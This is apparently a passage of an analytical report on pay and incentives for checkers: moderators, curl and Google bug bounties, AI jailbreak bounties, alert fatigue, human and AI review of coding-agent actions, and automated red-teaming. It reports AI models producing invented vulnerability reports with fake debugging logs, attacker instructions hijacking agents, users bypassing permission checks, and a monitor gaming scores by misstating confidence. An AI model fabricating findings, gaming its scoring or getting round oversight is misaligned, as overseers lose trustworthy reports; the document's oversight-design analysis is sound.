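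Extra effort can improve accuracy on some moderation tasks but not others. A moderator might well watch a whole video instead of the first ten seconds to earn a bonus. But if the rule is unclear, watching again won't resolve it, and the moderator can only try to earn the bonus by guessing what the quality reviewer will say.

### People who check AI

AI companies hire many people to label examples and judge models' answers, and their pay varies widely. On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by AITraining.jobs, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. For work in law, medicine and finance, the best-paying platform advertised $300 an hour to US residents and the worst-paying $24. *AI Video Evaluator*, an advertisement on the same site for a job open in most countries, offered $12 to $15 an hour. AITraining.jobs can earn referral fees from the platforms.

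Workers can earn less per hour than the advertised rate because some of their time is unpaid. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 union report on data workers in the United States, covers unpaid training, unpaid waiting for work, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics. A worker who earns $15 an hour for 30 hours but spends another ten hours waiting or training unpaid makes $11.25 an hour. In Kenya, workers for the labelling platform Remotasks told Equidem that they had to work unpaid overtime to meet client targets they hadn't been told about. When Equidem put its findings to the companies, OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, and Remotasks pointed to an anonymous hotline and other improvements, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third party cos for multinational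 tech firms*.

Platforms including TikTok and Facebook's owner, Meta, are also replacing moderators with AI. Elton (2026) reported TikTok's cuts in November in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gives two accounts of Meta's newer systems. Meta says they make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Employees say they miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often remove posts they shouldn't. Both accounts could be right, since an average can improve while some languages get worse. Meta's figure for mistakes also depends on who decided what counted as one.

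The cases AI leaves for people tend to be the most complex and distressing, according to HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025). If an employer keeps the old accuracy target after AI takes over the easy posts, moderators' scores will fall even if their judgement is as good as before.

Automated quality checks could also penalize reviewers for correcting an AI monitor if the checks make the same mistakes as the monitor. A former moderator told AlgorithmWatch that disagreeing with automated checks could affect bonuses, shifts and job security. Suppose a person reviews 100 verdicts by an AI monitor, ten of them wrong, and a second AI scores the person's work. The second AI gets the other 90 right but repeats eight of the ten mistakes. If the bonus requires a score of 95%, a reviewer who approves everything without looking gets it with 98%, while one who catches all ten mistakes scores 92%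 and misses it.

The same incentive can affect an AI monitor trained on people's verdicts. If those people earned bonuses by predicting a quality reviewer's decisions, the model will learn to predict those decisions too, including the mistaken ones. Testing the model on more verdicts from the same process would not reveal the problem, because those verdicts would contain the same mistakes.

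## Bug bounties at curl and Google after AI made reports cheap

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in software. Unlike a content moderator, a bounty hunter chooses what to inspect, has no quota and earns nothing for a wrong report. The project offering the bounty has to check every report, including the wrong ones. This worked while finding something to report took skill, but it became harder to sustain once anyone could ask an AI model to find a vulnerability and forward the answer. In 2026, the open-source project curl stopped paying for reports, and Google closed part of its open-source bounty.

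### When a report is worth sending

Let B be the reward for a valid report, c the cost of preparing one, and q the reporter's estimate of the chance that it is valid. Sending the report brings in qB − c on average, so it pays when

q > c/B.

If the reward is $500 and a report takes $50 worth of work, the reporter needs a 10% chance of being right to break even. If an AI model cuts the cost to 50 cents, a 0.1% chance is enough. Someone who sends 500 such reports spends $250 and makes a profit if one is valid.

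The project would set a much higher limit. If a maintainer spends $150 worth of time checking each report, and a real flaw is worth $3,000 to the project after it has paid the reward, the project wants only reports with at least a 5% chance of being valid. But the reporter doesn't pay the $150, so reports with a chance between 0.1% and 5% are still profitable to send, even though they cost the project more than they are worth.

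A deposit can close this gap. If the reporter pays D with each report and gets it back only when the report is valid, the threshold becomes

q > (c + D)/(B + D).

Medicare's refund rule has no penalty like losing the deposit. The deposit has to grow with the reward, as the table shows.

| Reward | Cost of preparing a report | Deposit | Sending pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $50 | None | 10% |
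| $500 | $0.50 | None | 0.1% |
| $500 | $0.50 | $20 | 3.9% |
| $10,000 | $0.50 | None | 0.005% |
| $10,000 | $0.50 | $20 | 0.2% |
| $10,000 | $0.50 | $400 | 3.9% |

Cutting the reward also raises the threshold, but it drives away careful reporters before low-effort ones. Someone who does $2,000 worth of careful work for a 50% chance of a valid report needs a reward above $4,000 to profit on average, while someone who spends 50 cents for a 1% chance needs only a reward above $50.

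### curl's bounty

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over networks, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, has told the story of its bounty on his blog, in *The pressure* (2026), and earlier posts. The bounty began in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. For much of that time the money came from a separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, so curl's main cost was the time its small security team spent on reports. The team also saved nothing by rejecting a good one.

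By early 2024, curl had received 415 reports. The team had confirmed 64 vulnerabilities (15%) and found another 77 reports informative, mostly because they described ordinary bugs. The other two thirds were neither, but the team could quickly discard the many that came from people who had only searched the code for suspicious patterns.

AI made bad reports longer and more convincing. In December 2023, a reporter with a decent record on HackerOne, the website that handled curl's reports, described a memory error in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the error. He asked several rounds of questions, got only more invented details, and closed the report that afternoon.

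In 2025, the number of reports to curl more than doubled, and the share that the team confirmed fell from one in six or seven to less than one in twenty. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports a talk in which Stenberg described a submission from May 2025 that included a record of a fake debugging session, which named a function that did not exist in curl. Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, which Stenberg thinks is why reporters called every flaw critical.

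curl tried cheaper measures before it gave up on payment. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports until people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day. Public shaming had some effect, though not enough.

The curl project ended its bounty on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bugs bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives" to find and make up problems in bad faith. It also moved its reporting to GitHub, a code-hosting site, but the team could not publish or label invalid reports there. On 1 March, curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

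From then on, Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), junk was no longer a problem. Reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them written with some help from AI, and the team confirmed 15% to 16% of them. By late May, the team was getting more than one report a day and had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. This was better for curl's users than for its maintainers, who had to assess every report and then write a fix, a test and a public advisory for each real flaw. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever, and his wife told him she was worried.

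curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg describes the month as a relief, with no emergencies. The backlog they feared did not arrive when they began accepting reports again, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. Seven reports came in the first week, and one was valid.

The quiet didn't last, and since 26 October curl, which still offers no rewards, has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), Stenberg invites anyone to help judge them. He expects reports to keep arriving in large numbers for months and calls the change a survival strategy.

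### Money or better tools

The timing suggests that the bounty had attracted the invented reports. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that ending it might not make much difference. Three weeks later he noted that reports had dropped off sharply, perhaps partly because of the move to GitHub. But in March curl returned to HackerOne, the site it had used in January, still without a bounty, and received few invented reports.

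Better tools seem to explain the rise in confirmed vulnerabilities better than the end of the reward does. For every 100 reports in 2025, curl received about 200 in spring 2026, and confirmed vulnerabilities rose from fewer than five to about 31. Ending a reward should reduce the number of bad reports, but that number barely changed, and it wouldn't help people find six times as many real flaws. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg says about 43% of 2026 reports described ordinary bugs, which leaves about 83 of the 200 as neither bugs nor vulnerabilities. The 2025 figure was at most 100, or about 76 if ordinary bugs were as common as in the bounty's early years.

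By April, however, the bad reports had changed. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, they tended to concern ordinary bugs or unclear documentation, which are mistakes an honest reporter could make.

AI tools were finding real faults by then. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, scans with several AI products led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl. AISLE, the company behind one of these products, found six of the 18 vulnerabilities that curl fixed in June (Paganini, 2026, *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*). People from at least 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, which curl's decision to stop paying can't have caused in their projects.

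Money also doesn't explain the flood of 2025 very well. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose. At Stenberg's talk, someone from a project that had never paid a bounty described a 600% increase. Finding a confirmed flaw in curl is good for a reporter's reputation, even without a reward. If the reporter values that boost at $50, a report that costs 50 cents to produce is worth sending at a 1% chance of success.

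Ending the payments probably drove away some people who were inventing flaws, but better AI models seem to account for most of the improvement. Better models may also explain why curl lost so little by not paying. When a real flaw takes little effort to find, recognition can be enough of a reward for reporting it, but it may not be enough for flaws that take an expert weeks to find.

### Google's pause

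Google launched its open-source bounty in August 2022. It covers projects such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular, with rewards from $100 to $31,337 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). In March 2026, Google's engineers warned of a surge in AI-generated reports. Some gave invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw, and others identified real coding errors in parts of a program that could never run (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

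*Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026) describes how Google tightened its rules. In March, Google began requiring proof for reports of memory errors in its two most important groups of projects. Reporters had to either reproduce the error in OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service, or point to a fix that the project's maintainers had already accepted. In April, Google stopped giving rewards or credit for product vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in the software itself, in the two less important groups.

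On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in any group. Google explained that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the "vast majority" were not valid. It still accepts reports about how it builds and distributes the software, such as exposed passwords for publishing a new version. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, notes that Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The pause appears to still be in force as of early December 2026.

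Google offered money and got mostly invalid automated reports in the same year that curl stopped paying and got better ones. This contrast is not clear evidence against paying, because the two projects may have had similar error rates. Even after curl's reports improved, about 85% of them were not vulnerabilities, and Google's announcement gave no percentage to compare.

Google may also need outside reports less than curl does. PageBreak, one of Google's AI agents, has found more than 500 vulnerabilities in the company's web applications. An outside report is less useful to a company that would soon have found the flaw itself, but takes just as much work to check.

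Google still pays bounties elsewhere. It paid a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expects to pay more in 2026, according to SecurityWeek. Some rewards for Chrome flaws are now a tenth of their former size, but a complete attack on the browser still earns up to $250,000. If a report costs 50 cents to produce, cutting the reward from $500 to $50 only raises the chance of success needed to break even from 0.1% to 1%. Keeping the large prize matters more than cutting the small ones, because it preserves the incentive for people who do weeks of careful work.

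### Keeping bad reports out

The most promising remedies use software for the first round of checking. A reporter can usually supply code that triggers a real flaw, but not an invented one. The recipient has to run that code, because an AI model can easily fake a written record of a test. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in years and supplied everything needed to reproduce the attack. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours.

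Google's proof rule did not prevent the October pause, but the rule covered only memory errors in the most important projects, so the pause is weak evidence against requiring proof. A more basic problem with requiring proof is that a test can show that a fault occurs without showing that it matters. Stenberg complains of reports in which AI models combine curl's options in ways that nobody is likely to use. Many of those faults are real but put almost no one at risk.

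Paying for fixes moves more of the work to the reporter. Google now directs researchers to a programme that pays $100 to $15,000 for security improvements, but only after the change has stayed in the project for a month. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google also now prefers Android and Chrome bounty reports that include proof, a working attack and ideally a suggested fix.

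curl's experience supports this approach. While bad vulnerability reports were overwhelming the team, bad code contributions were not, because about 200 automated checks rejected most of them before anyone had to look. The checks can't decide whether a fix was needed, though, and Stenberg finds that the fixes AI models propose usually need more work.

AI could also sort the incoming reports. Suppose 1,000 reports include 50 real vulnerabilities, and an AI filter passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Reviewers would read 140 reports instead of 1,000 and miss five of the vulnerabilities. But reporters with access to a similar model could keep rewriting a bad report until it passed.

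The closest evidence on how well such a filter would work comes from AI models' own findings in curl. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner reported 45 faults, and curl's team judged 41 of them to be real, of which five were vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs. In May, a report from Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the team accepted one. An AI filter could therefore probably remove most invented faults, but it would be less reliable at deciding which real faults affect security. It would have saved curl a lot of work in 2025 but would save less now that so many reports describe real faults.

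Reputation requirements have worked poorly at curl. A good reputation works like a deposit because a rejected report damages it, but a new account has nothing to lose. The reporter who took up much of Stenberg's day in December 2023 had a decent reputation score. Most people who report flaws to curl have never reported one to the project before, so a strict requirement would probably turn away many people who have found real flaws.

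Deposits look better in theory, but curl never tried them. Stenberg objected that international payments and refunds would create work, and that a fee would keep out some people with valid reports. The size of the deposit relative to the reward also matters. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 for a valid one. With 50 cents of other costs, a report would need a 52.5% chance of being valid for the reporter to break even. At the 15% success rate of curl's better years, a reporter would lose an average of $7.50 per report.

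The reader also thought the fees might be a "cash cow" for the project, which would give it a reason to reject valid reports. Olken similarly feared that governments holding inspectors' entry fees would dismiss honest inspectors. An outside body could hold the money instead. The project would also have to decide whether to refund deposits on reports of ordinary bugs, which are useful and made up 43% of the reports curl received.

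### Bounties for defeating an AI model's safeguards

AI developers pay people to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. A valid report shows that the model or the monitors around it missed something. Since a model's answers vary and many lapses are trivial, the developer has to define in advance what it will pay for.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of a fixed set of biological safety questions. The prompt had to work from a fresh conversation without triggering OpenAI's moderation system. OpenAI could pay smaller sums for partial success. It has since turned the contest into an ongoing private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models and raised the reward to $50,000.

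Jailbreaks of this kind are called universal because they work across many requests. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier Anthropic programme for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that used a similar standard. The programme offered up to $25,000 for a verified jailbreak that consistently got past the model's safeguards on many topics.

A fixed test makes a claim much easier to check than most reports to curl, because the developer can enter the prompt and look at the answers. Private entry also limits the number of claims. But an all-or-nothing test can discourage useful reports. A prompt that gets four of the five answers may be dangerous, but the person who finds it can't count on being paid.

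Paying only the first person to succeed discourages effort too. Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of finding a jailbreak that wins $25,000, but expects a 50% chance that a rival will find it first. The prize is then worth $1,250 on average, so the researcher would not do $2,000 worth of work for it. A developer can instead train an AI model to look for jailbreaks, with a training reward in place of the prize.

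Grading jailbreaks by severity would let developers pay for partial successes more predictably. In July 2026, Anthropic published a framework for this and opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) lists four criteria: how much capability the user gains, how many kinds of task the gain covers, how easily someone could turn the jailbreak into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. But if rewards rise with the grade, reporters will have a reason to exaggerate severity, as they did when curl paid up to $10,000 for a critical flaw.

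In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for misuses of its products that could lead to real harm, including some that are neither jailbreaks nor conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* gives the example of an attacker's text that takes control of someone else's AI agent. The bounty also covers leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and threats to account integrity. These categories are much broader than five fixed questions, so OpenAI's reviewers must judge more reports case by case, as curl's maintainers do.

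## What reviewers do when alarms are frequent and mostly false

curl's small security team assessed every report it received, at the cost of very long hours. Many reviewers can't do that. Security analysts, hospital doctors and people supervising AI agents often face more alarms than they can examine properly, and most of those alarms turn out not to matter. A monitor's pay affects how many flags it raises, but the number of violations anyone stops also depends on what the reviewer does with the flags.

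### A full queue

Suppose a reviewer has time to check 500 flags, in random order, from either monitor in the 10,000-item example. The stricter monitor raises 585 flags, 90 of them true, so the reviewer confirms about 77 violations. The looser monitor raises 2,078 flags, 98 of them true, so the reviewer confirms about 24. The reviewer finds fewer than a third as many violations with the looser monitor, even though it detects more of them.

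When the queue is full and in random order, the number of violations the reviewer confirms is 500 times the queue's precision. An extra flag therefore helps only if it is more likely to be true than the average flag in the queue, which has a 15.4% chance for the stricter monitor. If every flag were checked, a principal who considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false flag would normally want a flag on anything with more than a 2% chance of being a violation. But when the queue is full, a flag with a 5% chance of being true takes the place of one with a 15% chance, however bad a miss is.

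Ranking the flags by confidence removes most of this problem. If the two monitors are the same model at different settings, the looser one's 585 most suspicious flags are the ones the stricter one would have raised, so a reviewer who starts at the top of the list loses nothing if another 1,493 flags follow them.

The benefit depends on how good the ranking is. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested ways of ranking security alerts on eight datasets. Ranking by the severity label on each detection rule averaged 0.72 and was close to chance on three of the datasets. The best single clue was several different rules going off around the same machine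 or address within about an hour, which averaged 0.87. A weighted combination of five clues averaged 0.92 on datasets not used to set the weights.

The table applies those two averages to the example, assuming that the scores of true and false flags follow bell curves of equal width.

| Order of review | Violations confirmed, stricter monitor | Violations confirmed, looser monitor |
|---|---|---|
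| Random | 77 | 24 |
| Ranking with an AUROC of 0.72 | 87 | 52 |
| Ranking with an AUROC of 0.92 | 90 | 86 |

The 0.92 is probably too high for live monitoring. Most of the datasets came from simulated networks, and the ranking used alerts from after each event as well as before it. With only earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75. A reviewer deciding whether to stop an agent's next command has only the earlier alerts, so the better ranking can be used only in later review, such as when an analyst goes through yesterday's alerts.

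### Too little time

A reviewer may miss a violation because they have no time to open the flag, only glance at it, or have learned from earlier false alarms not to believe its source. More staff would help with the first problem but might do little for the other two.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, gives the clearest figures on how much time reviewers have for each alert. It covers 115 million network alerts at an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of the alerts were related to a successful attack. If all nine had spent eight hours a day just reviewing alerts, they would have had between 2 and 11 seconds for each one.

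The team did better than you would expect from those figures, because one attack can set off many alerts. A break-in through a database in November 2021 produced about 1,100 alerts, and an analyst needed to notice only one. The centre detected about two thirds of successful attacks on the day they happened. Even with more time for alerts, analysts would not have caught every attack, because four of the 11 in the period could not have been detected from the network alerts.

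About half of the alerts were benign triggers, meaning that the software had correctly matched a rule but the centre had a legitimate reason for the activity. At least another 27% concerned attacks that failed. This complicates paying per confirmed flag, because a monitor could earn a steady income from flags that are technically correct but need no response. The principal has to decide whether "confirmed" means that the rule matched or that someone should act.

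### Less attention for each alarm

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 allergy alerts at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

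Many of these overrides were probably right. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list.

A doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that physicians at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts. The physicians' two most common reasons, which made up 60% of the total, were that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. These reasons are weak evidence, though, because doctors in Birmingham told Masud and colleagues that prescribers expect the alerts and often pick a meaningless reason.

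More worryingly, the override rate in Birmingham barely varied between types of alert. Prescribers overrode 98.7% of alerts for the exact drug on the allergy list and 99% of alerts for a related drug. One would expect a bigger difference if they had been reading each alert.

Doctors do respond to alerts that give them new information. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 1,479 of the 2,361 warnings (63%). They accepted 96% of the warnings about patients with no previous prescription for such a painkiller, but only 40% of those about patients who had one.

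In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed over a million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, sent to 112 clinicians in and around New York. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year was associated with a 10% lower rate. Clinicians with more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and clinicians' response to six newly introduced reminders did not weaken over the following months.

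These results suggest that crowding and repetition reduce clinicians' acceptance of reminders more than a heavy workload or the passage of time does. But the reminders were not randomly assigned, and clinicians who received more of them may have received less useful ones. Clinicians who received more drug alerts also accepted more reminders, which is hard to explain by overload.

### Learned distrust

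Even when they aren't tired, people adjust how often they follow an alarm to how reliable they think it is. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises earlier experiments in which people learned that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and followed it about that often. When they had no way to check the alarms, they tended to follow all of them or ignore all of them.

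Acting on alarms only as often as they are correct is a poor strategy. A reviewer who acted on a random 15% of the stricter monitor's flags, to match its precision, would stop about 14 of the 90 violations. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false flag, acting on every flag does as much harm as 495 false flags, while ignoring them all does as much harm as 4,500.

In the paper's own experiment, participants could check the alarms. The 51 participants, recruited at an American university, judged 50 alarms about accounts with logins from two distant cities. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and the median share of its escalations that were correct was 33%, compared with 80% in the other group.

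Nearly all of that fall in precision is due to the second group's higher share of false alarms rather than worse judgement. On average, the first group escalated 78% of true alarms and, judging by its precision, about 20% of false ones. At those rates, the second group's 7 true and 43 false alarms would give a precision of 39%, and the group averaged 42%. It caught 69% of true alarms on average, and the difference from the first group's 78% could be due to chance. About 20 minutes of mostly false alarms therefore made people slower but not clearly worse at judging them. They received no feedback and had no other work to do, so they had less reason to distrust the alarms than an analyst who has chased false ones for months.

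Distrust of alerts can even prevent fatigue. A clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said of the hospital's alerts that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A survey of fatigue would not detect this distrust.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

A permission request from a coding agent is much like an alarm that is nearly always false. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do examine some of what it shows them. However, plans arrive less often than permission requests, and users may reject a plan because of personal preference.

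Many users also turn off the permission requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

The best evidence that attention declines comes from Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command. Testers stopped it about 17% of the time early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Since the command was always dangerous, the drop can't reflect a sensible decision to ignore useless alerts, as it might with the hospital figures. However, testers who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers, which would exaggerate the decline.

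OpenAI has also replaced most approval requests with an AI reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the reviewer's effect on 10,000 actions by the company's Codex agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage. The other 720 would previously have interrupted the user. The AI reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in three.

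In OpenAI's constructed tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and 99.3% of those caused by an attacker's hidden instructions. OpenAI also found that, on real traffic, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks requests users approve, but it is weaker evidence of good judgement, because some users had probably approved those requests without reading them.

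### Rare targets and the searcher's pay

Laboratory experiments can separate the effects of rarity from those of a busy workplace. In a study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People can miss even rarer targets more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

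Part of the explanation is a change in threshold. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people usually make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections, and give up sooner on images without a target. Someone paid by accuracy has good reason to do this. Let b be the base rate, and let the stake on an item be the difference in pay between a right and a wrong verdict. Flagging pays when the evidence is more likely to come from a violation than from an acceptable item by a factor of at least

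(1 − b)/b × (stake on acceptable items)/(stake on violations).

With equal stakes and a base rate of 50%, the factor is 1. At a base rate of 1% it is 99, so the searcher needs far stronger evidence before flagging. To bring the factor back to 1, the principal would have to multiply the stake on violations by 99.

*Homo economicus in visual search* (Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona, 2009) tested whether people respond to pay in this way. Subjects looked for a familiar object in cluttered scenes, while the experimenters varied how often it appeared, the reward for finding it and the penalty for missing it. Subjects detected fewer targets when targets were rare, but higher rewards for detection offset this. Their choices earned close to the most possible, once the experimenters allowed for people not perceiving a reward twice as large as exactly twice as good. This is direct evidence that pay changes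 what people flag in the direction the formula predicts.

A reward that lowers the threshold for flagging also produces more false flags, because it doesn't make the target any easier to see. The reward may help less if reviewers miss rare targets mainly because their attention lapses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that people's minds wander more often when there is seldom anything to find. Some misses are slips, and Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that misses fell sharply when searchers could correct their last response. This suggests that an undo button would be an easy improvement for reviewers who work quickly.

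### When the monitor is usually right

Better monitors bring the opposite risk, that people stop checking. Suppose a monitor stops 90% of dangerous actions and an alert user catches 60% of the rest, for a total of 96%. If a better monitor stops 95%, but the user trusts it and catches only 10% of what it misses, the total falls to 95.5%.

Users hand over more control as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's finding that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. They may be replacing approval of each step with occasional intervention, which could be a better use of their attention. Neither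 trend shows whether they catch more of the dangerous actions.

The planted-command test gives a rough idea of how much people add to a good monitor. Anthropic's classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. Users should be well placed to catch many of the classifier's mistakes, though, because in most of the misses that Anthropic examined in an earlier evaluation, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

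A good monitor also makes the remaining violations harder for people to find by making them rarer. About one in 940 of the items that the stricter monitor passes is a violation. Players found items that rare only 27% of the time, and a backchecker with the same detection rate would have to inspect about 3,500 passed items to find one violation.

### Fewer alarms, and tiers

Removing repeats looks like the safest way to cut alarms. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts in Ancker and colleagues' data were repeats, so a clinic could drop many of them and still give each warning once. Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts because the patient had apparently tolerated the drug, but they haven't tested whether that would be safe.

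Security teams can often write better rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that analysts did more unnecessary work when rules didn't limit repeated alerts or distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Applying its design principles at one security centre reduced the workload without reducing coverage. Teams can also silence an alarm by adding an exception, but *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that exceptions pile up and persist, and an attack that fits an old exception would raise no alarm.

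Giving the monitor more information can reduce both false alarms and misses. OpenAI found that an AI code reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could see the whole codebase and run the code than when it could only read the proposed change.

Tiers give the most urgent alarms a louder signal or a more senior reviewer. They help only if they match how urgent the alarms really are, and the weak results from ranking security alerts by severity show that they may not. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that tiered alerts in medicine have so far shown promise only in single-site studies. Better evidence comes from the coding agents, whose tiers cut 720 interruptions to three. A monitor that earns more for top-tier alarms will tend to put too many alarms in that tier, as curl's reporters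 did.

### Planted targets

Planting known violations can keep reviewers alert as well as measure their recall. If ten of 1,000 items are violations and the principal plants 100 more, violations rise from 1% to 10% of the items, and reviewers have a tenth more work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searching for rare letters missed fewer of them when the experimenters mixed in known targets and told them afterwards whether they had been right. The benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real one, so planting familiar attacks may not help reviewers notice a new kind.

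*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that, in an experimental screening task, inserting test cases did not catch more cancers than having two people read each image. Having two readers adds more than a tenth to the workload, so inserting test cases could still be the better choice on a small budget.

### Charging the sender of a false alarm

A supplier of alarm software can suffer badly from a missed attack but loses little when a false alarm wastes ten minutes of an analyst's time. Charging the supplier for false alarms would correct this imbalance, but there is hardly any direct evidence on how well such charges work in hospitals or security centres. The search experiments do show that people respond to penalties, and a developer can easily add one to an AI monitor's training.

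The right penalty for a rejected flag depends on the queue. Paying a monitor $50 for each confirmed flag and docking it $1 for each rejected one suits a principal who fears misses, but only if the reviewer can check every flag. If the queue is full and in random order, the monitor should flag a case only when the probability that it is real is at least the queue's precision, meaning the share of flags that are correct. For the stricter monitor, whose precision is 15.4%, that requires a penalty of about $9.

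Ranking the flags allows a lower charge, but it also gives a monitor paid for confirmed flags a reason to overstate its confidence, because flags ranked too low to be reviewed earn nothing. The principal can prevent this by making the penalty depend on the stated probability. If the penalty is the square of the gap between that probability and the outcome (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise), the penalty for a false flag is 0.81 at a stated 90% and 0.04 at a stated 20%. The monitor then does best by reporting its actual estimate. The reviewer still has to check a random sample from the bottom of the list, because otherwise the monitor could avoid the penalty by giving low probabilities to any items it found difficult.

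## Automated red-teaming, rewarded for each successful attack

One form of automated red-teaming trains an AI model to find jailbreaks instead of paying people to find them. One model (the attacker) writes inputs, the developer's model (the target) answers them, and a third model (the judge) scores whether each answer is harmful. The judge's score is the attacker's training reward. This is like paying a monitor per detection, with the judge as the reviewer, except that the attacker provokes the violations it reports.

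Rewarding each successful attack works well for producing them, but the hundredth copy of a successful input gets the same reward as the first. An input that the judge wrongly counts as a success also gets the same reward as one that defeats the target's safeguards.
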